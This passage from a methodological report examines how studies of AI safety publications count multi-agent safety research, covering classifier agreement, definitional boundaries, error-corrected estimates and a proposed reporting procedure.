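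The gate is a strict version of the motivation rule. The invented abstract met the ordinary rule with a single closing sentence about preventing conflict between AI systems, but a model could reasonably classify that sentence as a side note and score the paper 1.

### How reliable the gate is

To test the gate, Silva and Oduro gave the same instructions to a second model, Gemma 4, for a sample of 454 papers. After they weighted the sample to represent all the papers, the two models agreed on 85% of decisions. This is less impressive than it sounds, because most papers pass the gate, and two models that passed most papers at random would also agree often. A statistic called Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

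$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

where $p_o$ is the agreement observed and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. Suppose two models each pass 80% of papers at random. Both pass the same paper 64% of the time and both reject it 4% of the time, so they agree on 68% of papers. If they actually agreed on 85%, kappa would be (0.85 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68), or about 0.53. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce.

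Kappa for the gate was 0.46 (95% confidence interval 0.30 to 0.61), which researchers usually call moderate agreement. Kappa can be misleadingly low when one answer is much more common than the other. Gwet's AC1, a similar measure that is less sensitive to this imbalance, was 0.79. One of the two researchers also read 34 papers on which the models disagreed about the gate, and agreed with the original model on 29.

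The published figures also suggest that the count might be too low. Agreement of 85% and a kappa of 0.46 imply that the models would have agreed on about 72% of papers by chance. Since the original model passed 77% of papers, Gemma must have passed roughly 90%, so a count based on Gemma's decisions would include more safety papers. The human reviewer mostly preferred the stricter decisions, but was applying the same definitions.

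This test provides little evidence about multi-agent papers because, apart from papers chosen for their focus on race, the sample contained only 100 safety papers. At the rate found in the full study, about one of those would be on multi-agent safety.

### Game theory papers in the first round

Silva and Oduro checked the first round in the same way, with a sample of 400 papers. The two models disagreed about whether to keep 30 of them. The human reviewer thought the original model was wrong about 18 of the 30, all of which it had kept and should have dropped. Some of these were game theory papers that mentioned fairness only as a motivating example.

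The check found no cases of the opposite mistake, in which the model rejected game theory papers that were relevant to safety. But it could easily have missed them, because the reviewer read only the papers on which the models disagreed. Two models with the same instructions might both reject a paper on bargaining between AI agents.

The sample was also too small to reveal a rare mistake. The first round dropped about 61,000 papers, and the sample included 200 of them. If 100 of the 61,000 were relevant multi-agent papers, a random sample of 200 would contain none of them about 72% of the time. The first round could therefore have lost most unlabelled multi-agent research despite 98% overall agreement on which papers to keep.

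### Sorting the *Mind the Gap!* papers again

The most direct evidence on how definitions affect a count comes from papers that two studies both classified. Roytburg and Miller used keywords and a language model to find safety and ethics papers for *Mind the Gap!*. Silva and Oduro matched 4,317 of those papers to their own collection by title, year and venue, then checked how their first round had classified each one.

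| Class in *Whose Safety?* | 1,882 papers called safety in *Mind the Gap!* | 344 called explainability | 2,091 called ethics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 27.3% | 19.2% | 4.7% |
| Ethics | 9.6% | 18.3% | 81.1% |
| Reliability and explainability | 31.0% | 44.5% | 4.5% |
| General machine learning | 32.1% | 18.0% | 9.6% |

Only about 514 of the 1,882 safety papers stayed in the safety category, and some of those would later have failed the motivation gate. The two studies agreed much more closely on the ethics category.

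Two differences account for most of the disagreement. First, Roytburg and Miller counted robustness, uncertainty and verification as safety, whereas Silva and Oduro put them in a separate reliability class so that ordinary performance improvements would not count as safety. Second, the papers that moved to general machine learning mostly used safety vocabulary in another sense. Silva and Oduro mention conservative reinforcement learning, in which an agent avoids actions for which it has little data. Constrained multi-agent reinforcement learning could also be classed as general machine learning, since "safe" in that field often means that robots do not collide.

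Readers who prefer the broader definition can add the reliability class to the safety class. This would keep 58% of the 1,882 papers but add little multi-agent research. The reliability class might include work on faulty teammates, but papers on social dilemmas would more likely be in general machine learning. The comparison also covers only papers that matched a keyword in *Mind the Gap!*, so it leaves out *Melting Pot*, which matched none of the published keywords.

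### Why one share is twice the other

Multi-agent papers make up 1.9% of safety papers in the LessWrong count and 0.9% in *Whose Safety?*. They make up 0.08% and 0.03% of all accepted papers, respectively. The two counts differ in years, venues, instructions and models, so the gap has several possible causes.

The two studies were similarly strict about what counts as safety, which rules out a difference in strictness as an explanation. For 2020 to 2025, the LessWrong count covers 41,114 papers from ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, and *Whose Safety?* covers 40,885 from the same conferences, with identical totals for 2020, 2022 and 2023. Although *Whose Safety?* also covers seven other venues, the two studies found similar shares of safety papers each year.

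| Year | Safety papers, LessWrong count | Share of accepted papers | Safety papers, *Whose Safety?* | Share of accepted papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 | 0.3% | Not covered | Not covered |
| 2020 | 26 | 0.7% | 34 | 0.5% |
| 2021–2022 | 79 | 0.8% | 126 | 0.7% |
| 2023 | 101 | 1.5% | 160 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 370 | 4.2% | 580 | 4.0% |
| 2025 | 744 | 6.1% | 1,282 | 6.4% |
| 2026, without NeurIPS | 999 | 8.3% | Not covered | Not covered |

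The extra year could explain the whole gap or none of it. In the LessWrong count, 43% of the safety papers are from 2026, a year Silva and Oduro left out because some conferences had not yet published their papers. If 33 of the 45 multi-agent papers were from 2026, the other 12 would be 0.9% of the safety papers from earlier years, the same share as in *Whose Safety?*. This is plausible, because interest in language-model agents has grown quickly. But if the multi-agent share of safety papers was the same every year, only about 19 of the 45 would be from 2026, and the gap would need another explanation. The LessWrong project's public data would show how many of the 45 are from 2026.

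The effect of the additional venues is also uncertain. About 41% of the papers in *Whose Safety?* come from outside the three shared conferences. Half of those are from language-processing conferences, where safety researchers may write more about attacks on chatbots than about groups of agents, which would lower the multi-agent share. But 12,092 papers come from AAAI, a general AI conference that publishes a good deal of multi-agent research, which could raise the share. Neither study covers the multi-agent conference AAMAS.

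*Whose Safety?* and the LessWrong count use nearly the same list of subjects, but only *Whose Safety?* includes evaluations of harm and trustworthiness (91 papers) and third-party audits (13 papers). A test of whether groups of agents behave badly might fit under evaluations just as well as under multi-agent safety.

There is some evidence that the models also separated other subjects differently. The LessWrong count has slightly more papers on adversarial robustness than on red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses). *Whose Safety?* has more than three times as many papers on red-teaming as on adversarial robustness. Different years and venues may explain part of the difference, but the two subjects are so close that a small change in the instructions could move many papers from one to the other.

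The one-subject rule probably lowered both counts. A paper about attacking a team of language-model agents covers both red-teaming and multi-agent safety, but it can be counted under only one. The second model in *Whose Safety?* could record a secondary subject, but the count of 19 includes only papers whose main subject was multi-agent safety. Because both studies used the rule, it explains the gap between their counts only if their models classified such papers differently.

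In Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's enlarged collection, where a paper could be labelled with up to three risks, about 4% to 10% of papers dealt with at least one multi-agent risk. This gives a rough idea of the share without the rule. However, some of the papers came from organisations that specialise in these subjects, so the number of labels only partly explains the higher share.

The totals alone are not enough to separate the effects of the instructions, the motivation gate and the choice of model. A better test would use the same model to apply both sets of instructions to the 2020–2025 papers from the three shared conferences. Any remaining difference would come from the definitions and the rules for applying them. The two shares would be the same if the model in *Whose Safety?* had moved only 23 papers, about 1% of its safety papers, into multi-agent safety.

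### A category that includes single agents

Some surveys use a category broader than multi-agent safety. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) studied 1,178 papers on safety and reliability from five AI companies and six American universities. A language model assigned each paper to one of eight categories, including "Multi-Agent and Agentic Safety". This category covers coordination problems and conflict between agents, but also the risks of a single agent acting on its own. Any count of its papers would overstate the amount of multi-agent safety research if many of them were about single agents.

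Even so, Strauss and colleagues describe research in this area as "notably absent" from the companies' work. This is hard to interpret because their subject was generative AI, so they started with papers that mentioned language models, transformers or a few similar terms in the title or abstract. *Melting Pot* trains small agents by reinforcement learning, and this search would probably miss it and many other DeepMind papers on cooperation. The finding is better evidence about generative AI, where companies had published little on agents by March 2025.

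Strauss and colleagues also split credit for each paper among its authors, which reduces the figures for joint work. If one of a paper's ten authors works at Google DeepMind, DeepMind receives a tenth of a paper. Delaney and colleagues' preprint search would have given DeepMind the whole paper if that person were the first author and nothing otherwise. The choice matters for this subject because research on interactions between different companies' agents may well involve authors from several organisations. Strauss and colleagues left numbers below ten out of their main chart of paper counts, which makes small categories hard to see.

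### The *Shallow review* and its six multi-agent agendas

The *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* gives multi-agent work more space than any of these studies. Arb Research's reviewers looked at more than 2,000 links to papers, organisations and posts, mostly from December 2024 to November 2025, and kept about 700. They grouped the work into research agendas and put six of these under the heading "Multi-agent first". They estimated how many full-time researchers each agenda had.

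| Agenda | Works listed | Estimated full-time researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Aligning to context | 8 | 5 |
| Aligning to the social contract | 8 | 5–10 |
| Theory for aligning multiple AIs | 12 | 10 |
| Tools for aligning multiple AIs | 12 | 10–15 |
| Aligned to who? | 9 | 5–15 |
| Aligning what? | 13 | 5–10 |

Only the two agendas on aligning multiple AIs closely match multi-agent safety as Hammond and colleagues define it. These agendas include papers on collusion between agents, commitments, and ways to test groups of agents. "Aligned to who?" is about respecting the values of different people and cultures, which is a problem even with one AI system. *Technical AI safety research taxonomy attempt (2025)* similarly lists pluralistic alignment as an example of multi-agent alignment. In both schemes, "multi-agent" can refer to many people as well as many AI systems.

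The six agendas list 62 entries in total, but the reviewers allowed a work to appear more than once. "Distributional AGI Safety" is under both "Tools for aligning multiple AIs" and "Aligning what?", and at least two other papers also appear twice, so there are at most 59 different works. Allowing repeats avoids the main weakness of single labels, which is that a paper that fits two subjects is counted under only one. However, anyone totalling the agendas has to remove the duplicates.

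The staff estimates are harder to add up because seven of the nine people named under tools for aligning multiple AIs, including Critch, Hammond and Conitzer, are also named under theory. If the reviewers counted these people's time twice, the combined figure of 20 to 25 full-time researchers for the two agendas could be too high.

The *Shallow review* defines technical AI safety as work intended to prevent future AI systems from having large unintended harmful effects. This is close to the motivation rule, but the reviewers did not require a safety label in the title. Their category for tools for aligning multiple AIs includes a paper on automated mechanism design by Liu, Guo and Conitzer, and their theory category includes one on how social conventions emerge in groups of language models. The reviewers may have recognised such papers partly by their authors, which a language model given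 only a title and abstract could not do.

This approach depends heavily on what the reviewers know. They spent about two hours on each entry and acknowledged that they mostly found work that was already easy to recognise. A reader reported that three titles in a section on another subject did not exist, although their links led to real work. Counting by link would be safer than counting by title.

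The 24 works under the two closest agendas are about 3% of the 700 links the reviewers kept, and all 62 listings are about 9%. These percentages are rough because the 700 include some links to organisations and the 62 include duplicates. They are also not directly comparable with the conference shares, because the *Shallow review* includes blog posts and preprints and covers only one year.

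## How far the count moves when the boundary moves

A looser counting rule can make the multi-agent share of safety research several times larger. Some inputs to this estimate are assumptions because the report's sources do not measure them.

### Adding unlabelled MARL papers

The starting point is the count of papers at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS that placed 45 of 2,328 safety papers, or 1.9%, under multi-agent safety. Assume that MARL papers outside those 2,328 make up 1.5% of the 55,794 accepted papers, which is 837. If a looser rule accepts a fraction $k$ of them, the multi-agent share of safety research becomes

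$$\frac{45 + 837k}{2{,}328 + 837k}$$

The new papers also appear in the denominator because they join the safety total.

| Assumed fraction of the 837 accepted | Multi-agent papers | Share of safety papers | Share of all accepted papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45 | 1.9% | 0.08% |
| 5% | 87 | 3.7% | 0.16% |
| 20% | 212 | 8.5% | 0.38% |
| 50% | 464 | 16.9% | 0.83% |

A rule that counts 5% of the papers as safety research might include only those with a clear link between the agents' behaviour and harm to people, while one that counts 50% might also include most work on coordination and collision avoidance.

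The share depends as much on the estimate of 837 MARL papers as on the fraction of them counted as safety research. If the true number of MARL papers were half as large, counting 20% of them would give a share of 5.3%, and if it were twice as large, 14.3%. Including papers on game theory and agent security would raise the share further.

### Applying the broad rule evenly

The higher shares are misleading when compared with those of other safety subjects, because only multi-agent safety has been counted under a looser rule. Other subjects also have related papers that are not labelled as safety. *Whose Safety?*, for example, counts research on adversarial robustness as safety if it concerns language models or agents, but as reliability if it concerns narrow vision models. The small agents trained in Melting Pot are also narrow, so an analyst who adds papers about them but leaves out those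 about vision models overstates the size of multi-agent safety relative to robustness.

If the broad rule also triples the rest of safety research, from 2,283 papers to 6,849, the multi-agent share in the 20% case is 3.0% (212 of 7,061 papers) instead of 8.5%.

| Assumed fraction of MARL papers accepted | Rest of safety unchanged | Rest doubles (assumed) | Rest triples (assumed) |
|---|---|---|---|
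| None | 1.9% | 1.0% | 0.7% |
| 5% | 3.7% | 1.9% | 1.3% |
| 20% | 8.5% | 4.4% | 3.0% |
| 50% | 16.9% | 9.2% | 6.3% |

If a rule multiplies multi-agent papers and all other safety papers by the same factor, the multi-agent share stays at 1.9%. If the other safety papers triple, multi-agent papers must also triple, to 135, to keep that share. For that to happen, 90 of the 837 MARL papers, or about 11%, would have to qualify as safety research. If fewer qualify, the broader definition of safety makes multi-agent work look less important, even though the number of multi-agent papers has grown.

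There is some evidence that tripling is a reasonable assumption. Among the 4,317 papers that both *Mind the Gap!* and *Whose Safety?* classified, *Mind the Gap!* used a broader definition and counted 1,882 as safety papers, or 2,226 with explainability. *Whose Safety?* counted about 680, so the ratio is between 2.8 and 3.3. But all of these papers had matched a keyword in *Mind the Gap!*, so the ratio could be quite different for a whole conference.

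Widening only one category is fine if the question is how many multi-agent safety papers exist. It is also fine if the question is what share of all accepted papers they make up, because the total number of accepted papers does not depend on how safety is defined.

### Correcting a total for errors

So far the arithmetic has assumed that every paper is classified correctly. If a search has recall $r$ and false-positive rate $f$, and a corpus of $N$ papers contains $T$ relevant ones, the expected number found is

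$$\text{found} = rT + f(N - T)$$

Solving for $T$ gives an estimate of the true count:

$$T = \frac{\text{found} - fN}{r - f}$$

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives the same formula for shares and credits it to Rogan and Gladen (1978). *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends it when a language model marks answers as right or wrong. It works equally well when a model marks papers as relevant or irrelevant.

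Suppose a search of 10,000 papers finds 260 and has a recall of 60% (all assumed). The estimate depends heavily on the false-positive rate.

| Assumed false-positive rate | Estimated true count | Relevant papers among the 260 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 271 | 163 |
| 2% | 103 | 62 |
| 3% | Below zero | None |

At a false-positive rate of 1%, the raw total of 260 is slightly too low, and at 2% it is two and a half times the true count. Lee and colleagues show that a raw share is too high whenever the true share is below $f/(f + 1 - r)$, where $f$ is the false-positive rate and $r$ is the recall. With 60% recall, this threshold is 2.4% when $f$ is 1% and 4.8% when $f$ is 2%.

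A negative estimate means that the assumed error rates alone would produce more than 260 papers. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which used the formula to estimate how often reviewers made similar points, set negative results to zero. For a paper count, such a zero would mean only that the search could not distinguish relevant papers from its mistakes.

### Why small categories are so sensitive

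In the example, nearly all of the 10,000 papers are irrelevant, so raising the false-positive rate by one percentage point lowers the estimate by about 170 papers. If the category contains 100 papers, that drop is larger than the whole category. For a category of 3,000 papers in the same corpus, the same change would lower the estimate by about 120, or 4%.

The count of 45 multi-agent papers is especially sensitive to false positives. Even if none of the 55,794 accepted papers were relevant, a false-positive rate of 0.08% would produce about 45.

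An early Covid-19 antibody survey in Santa Clara County, California, had the same problem. It found 50 positive results, or 1.5% of the people tested, using a test with a measured false-positive rate of 0.5%. According to *Estimation of Covid-19 Prevalence from Serology Tests* (2020), the data could not rule out a true rate of zero, and a false-positive rate one point lower would raise the estimate by about 1.3 points. *Bayesian Beta-Binomial Prevalence Estimation Using an Imperfect Test* (2020) found that the probability distribution for the true rate had a second peak at zero, even though common sense ruled out zero infections.

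Measuring the false-positive rate more precisely takes a surprising amount of work. Lee and colleagues give a formula for the uncertainty of the corrected share $\theta = T/N$:

$$\text{Var}(\theta) = \frac{\dfrac{p(1-p)}{N} + (1-\theta)^2\,\dfrac{f(1-f)}{m_0} + \theta^2\,\dfrac{r(1-r)}{m_1}}{(r-f)^2}$$

$p$ is the share of papers found, and $m_0$ and $m_1$ are the numbers of irrelevant and relevant papers that people checked by hand to measure $f$ and $r$. When $\theta$ is about 1%, the recall term is almost zero and the false-positive term dominates.

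Suppose people check 200 irrelevant papers and 50 relevant ones, and measure a false-positive rate of 2% and a recall of 60%. The 95% interval for the true count would then be about 103 ± 336 papers, or anywhere from zero to about 440. Checking 1,500 irrelevant papers instead of 200 would narrow the interval only to about ± 134.

Reading the 260 papers that the search found is much more efficient. At five minutes each, this takes about 22 hours, and it removes the false positives if the readers judge correctly. Dividing the number of relevant papers by the recall then gives an estimated total of 103 if 62 are relevant, or 271 if 163 are.

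The remaining uncertainty is about recall, which is hard to measure for unlabelled papers. If an analyst tested the search only on labelled papers and measured a recall of 90% instead of the true 60%, the estimate would fall from 103 to 69. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) notes that the correction requires recall to exceed the false-positive rate, and *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that it becomes unstable when the two are close. For example, with 260 papers found and a false-positive rate of 2%, lowering recall from 10% to 5% would raise the estimate from 750 relevant papers to 2,000.

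A count of zero can also be uninformative. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of language models that look for faults in other AI systems' conversations, makes this point about detectors that miss most faults. If five relevant papers exist, a search with 20% recall will miss all of them about a third of the time.

### Whole and partial credit

Many unlabelled papers are only partly relevant, such as studies that cover both hostile teammates and ordinary noise. Counting such a paper in full overstates the amount of safety research, and leaving it out understates it.

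One solution is to give each paper a weight between 0 and 1. Assume that 5% of the 837 MARL papers are mainly about harm from interactions between AI systems and get a weight of 1. Another 15% are partly about it and get 0.5, and 30% are slightly relevant and get 0.1. The total is

$$42 + 0.5 \times 126 + 0.1 \times 251 \approx 130$$

If multi-agent papers were weighted by relevance, they would make up 7.1% of safety research, compared with 16.9% if they all counted in full. Raising the lowest weight from 0.1 to 0.3 would increase the share to 9.0%, because so many of the papers are only slightly relevant. For a fair comparison, papers on interpretability and other safety topics would need weights too.

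Weights also depend on judgements that are harder to make consistently. In *Whose Safety?*, two language models agreed well on which broad subject group a safety or ethics paper belonged to (kappa 0.83), but less well on the motivation gate (kappa 0.46). A weighted total can therefore look more precise than a simple count even though it depends on less reliable judgements.

Dividing a paper's credit between subjects doesn't settle where to draw the boundary, but it does solve a different problem. If each paper gets only one label, it goes uncounted under its other subjects, and if it can get several, it is counted more than once. With divided credit, a paper on attacks against a team of agents could add half a point to red-teaming and half to multi-agent safety.

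### Whether papers measure effort

Even a perfect count of papers may be a poor measure of how much work people are doing. In *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, the estimated number of full-time researchers per listed output varies widely between agendas.

| Agenda | Outputs listed | Estimated full-time researchers | Researchers per output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theory for aligning multiple AIs | 12 | 10 | 0.8 |
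| Tools for aligning multiple AIs | 12 | 10–15 | 0.8–1.3 |
| Sparse coding | 44 | 50–100 | 1.1–2.3 |
| Causal abstractions | 3 | 10–30 | 3.3–10 |
| Pragmatic interpretability | 3 | 30–60 | 10–20 |

The last three agendas are about understanding how models work internally. The two multi-agent agendas together list 24 outputs, a little over half as many as sparse coding. Their combined staff is 20% to 50% the size of sparse coding's, so multi-agent work looks bigger when measured by outputs than by staff.

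These ratios are rough because the lists omit some outputs. The figure for pragmatic interpretability is especially doubtful because the review gives the same staff estimate and the same ten names for "other interpretability", which has 19 outputs. The review may have listed one group of people twice, in which case the ratio for the two agendas together is between 1.4 and 2.7.

Staff estimates also depend on where the boundary is drawn. A MARL researcher who spends one day a week on social dilemmas counts as a fifth of a full-time safety researcher only if social dilemmas count as safety. Time is also harder to observe than papers, because few researchers publish records of how they spend it.

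Paper counts miss unpublished work. Delaney and colleagues noted that companies may have good reasons to keep some research private, such as to avoid helping attackers defeat their safeguards. This could affect multi-agent safety more than most subjects, since publishing a method for detecting collusion might help agents or their operators evade it. A company may also fix a problem in its own system without writing a paper about it.

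### Greenblatt's objection to counting papers

Stein-Perlman (2024) shared Delaney and colleagues' study in a LessWrong post titled *IAPS*. One commenter took the small number of company papers as strong evidence that most safety research comes from elsewhere. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt replied that counting papers "isn't going to be a good strategy". Greenblatt thought researchers outside the companies had probably made more total progress on safety, but wanted to compare progress weighted by quality.

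This objection is serious because one paper that shows how to detect collusion reliably could be worth more than fifty that each report a slightly better score in a simple game. A looser counting rule makes the problem worse if it adds many papers of little practical use. Stein-Perlman agreed that counting was crude because it ignores quality and can miss valuable work that is not a paper, but called it the best method then available for comparing companies' safety publications, perhaps supplemented by friends' impressions.

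Weighting papers by quality raises the same difficulties as the effect rule. Critch's scores would give each paper on computational social choice more than twice as much weight as the rival commenter's would. Citations are easier to measure, but they reflect attention as well as quality, and a paper on auctions may have many citations unrelated to AI safety. *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) used 12 measures of impact, collaboration and authorship because any single measure has limitations. Any weighted count still requires deciding which papers belong to the field.

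Counting still has some advantages. Anyone can check a published list of papers, whereas a quality score may depend on one expert's unstated reasons. Large differences in counts can also hold despite considerable disagreement about quality. The conference count included 657 papers on interpretability and 45 on multi-agent safety, so the average multi-agent paper would have to be worth about 15 interpretability papers for the two subjects to have equal total value. If a looser rule raised the multi-agent count to 212 and left interpretability unchanged, it would have to be worth only about three, and interpretability's larger total would be much easier to dispute.

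Counts are also useful for following a subject over time if their error stays constant, since it then affects every year in the same way. The error may change if authors start to use safety vocabulary for work they were already doing, or if AI tools let each researcher write more papers. Either could look like growth in effort.

### A procedure for reporting counts

The most informative report would give several totals under nested rules, with each broader total including every paper in the narrower ones. The rules below all concern interactions between AI systems.

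| Level | Test for inclusion | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled | Studies harm from interactions and presents itself as AI safety or alignment research | Duclaux and colleagues on programs that read each other's code |
| Motivated | Studies such harm and states an aim of preventing harm from AI, in any words | Calvano and colleagues on pricing algorithms |
| Problem-based | Studies such harm, whatever its stated aim | Meulemans and colleagues on learning to cooperate |
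| Foundational | Offers methods or theory that could help with such harm | Wittner's review of communication between agents |

Anyone who also reports shares should apply the same four levels to the rest of safety research. Agent security papers need a separate line at each level.

The next step is to check a random sample of unlabelled papers by hand. A small sample from the whole corpus would probably contain few or no relevant papers, so it is better to sample more heavily from fields where they are likely, such as multi-agent reinforcement learning, than from the rest.

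Suppose people read 200 of the assumed 837 MARL papers and judge 40 of them relevant. The estimate for all 837 would be 167, with a 95% interval of about 127 to 208. The multi-agent share of safety would then be between 7.0% and 10.0% if the rest of safety stayed the same, a narrower range than the 3.7% to 16.9% in the first table. At five minutes a paper, the reading would take about 17 hours.

Two people should classify the sample independently, because disagreement between them can change the estimate as much as sampling error can. If one accepts 50 of the 200 papers and the other accepts 30, the estimated shares are 10.0% and 7.0%, as far apart as the ends of the interval above. The report should give both results and the rate of agreement as they stood before the two discussed their differences. If language models do the first sorting, the two people should also read some papers the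 models agree on, which the human check in *Whose Safety?* left out.

The team should publish its search terms, its instructions to any language model, and a list of every paper with each coder's decision. The list should include rejected papers so that anyone who prefers a broader rule can recount. A flow diagram showing how many papers each step removed would also help, as a commenter on Stein-Perlman's post told Delaney and colleagues.
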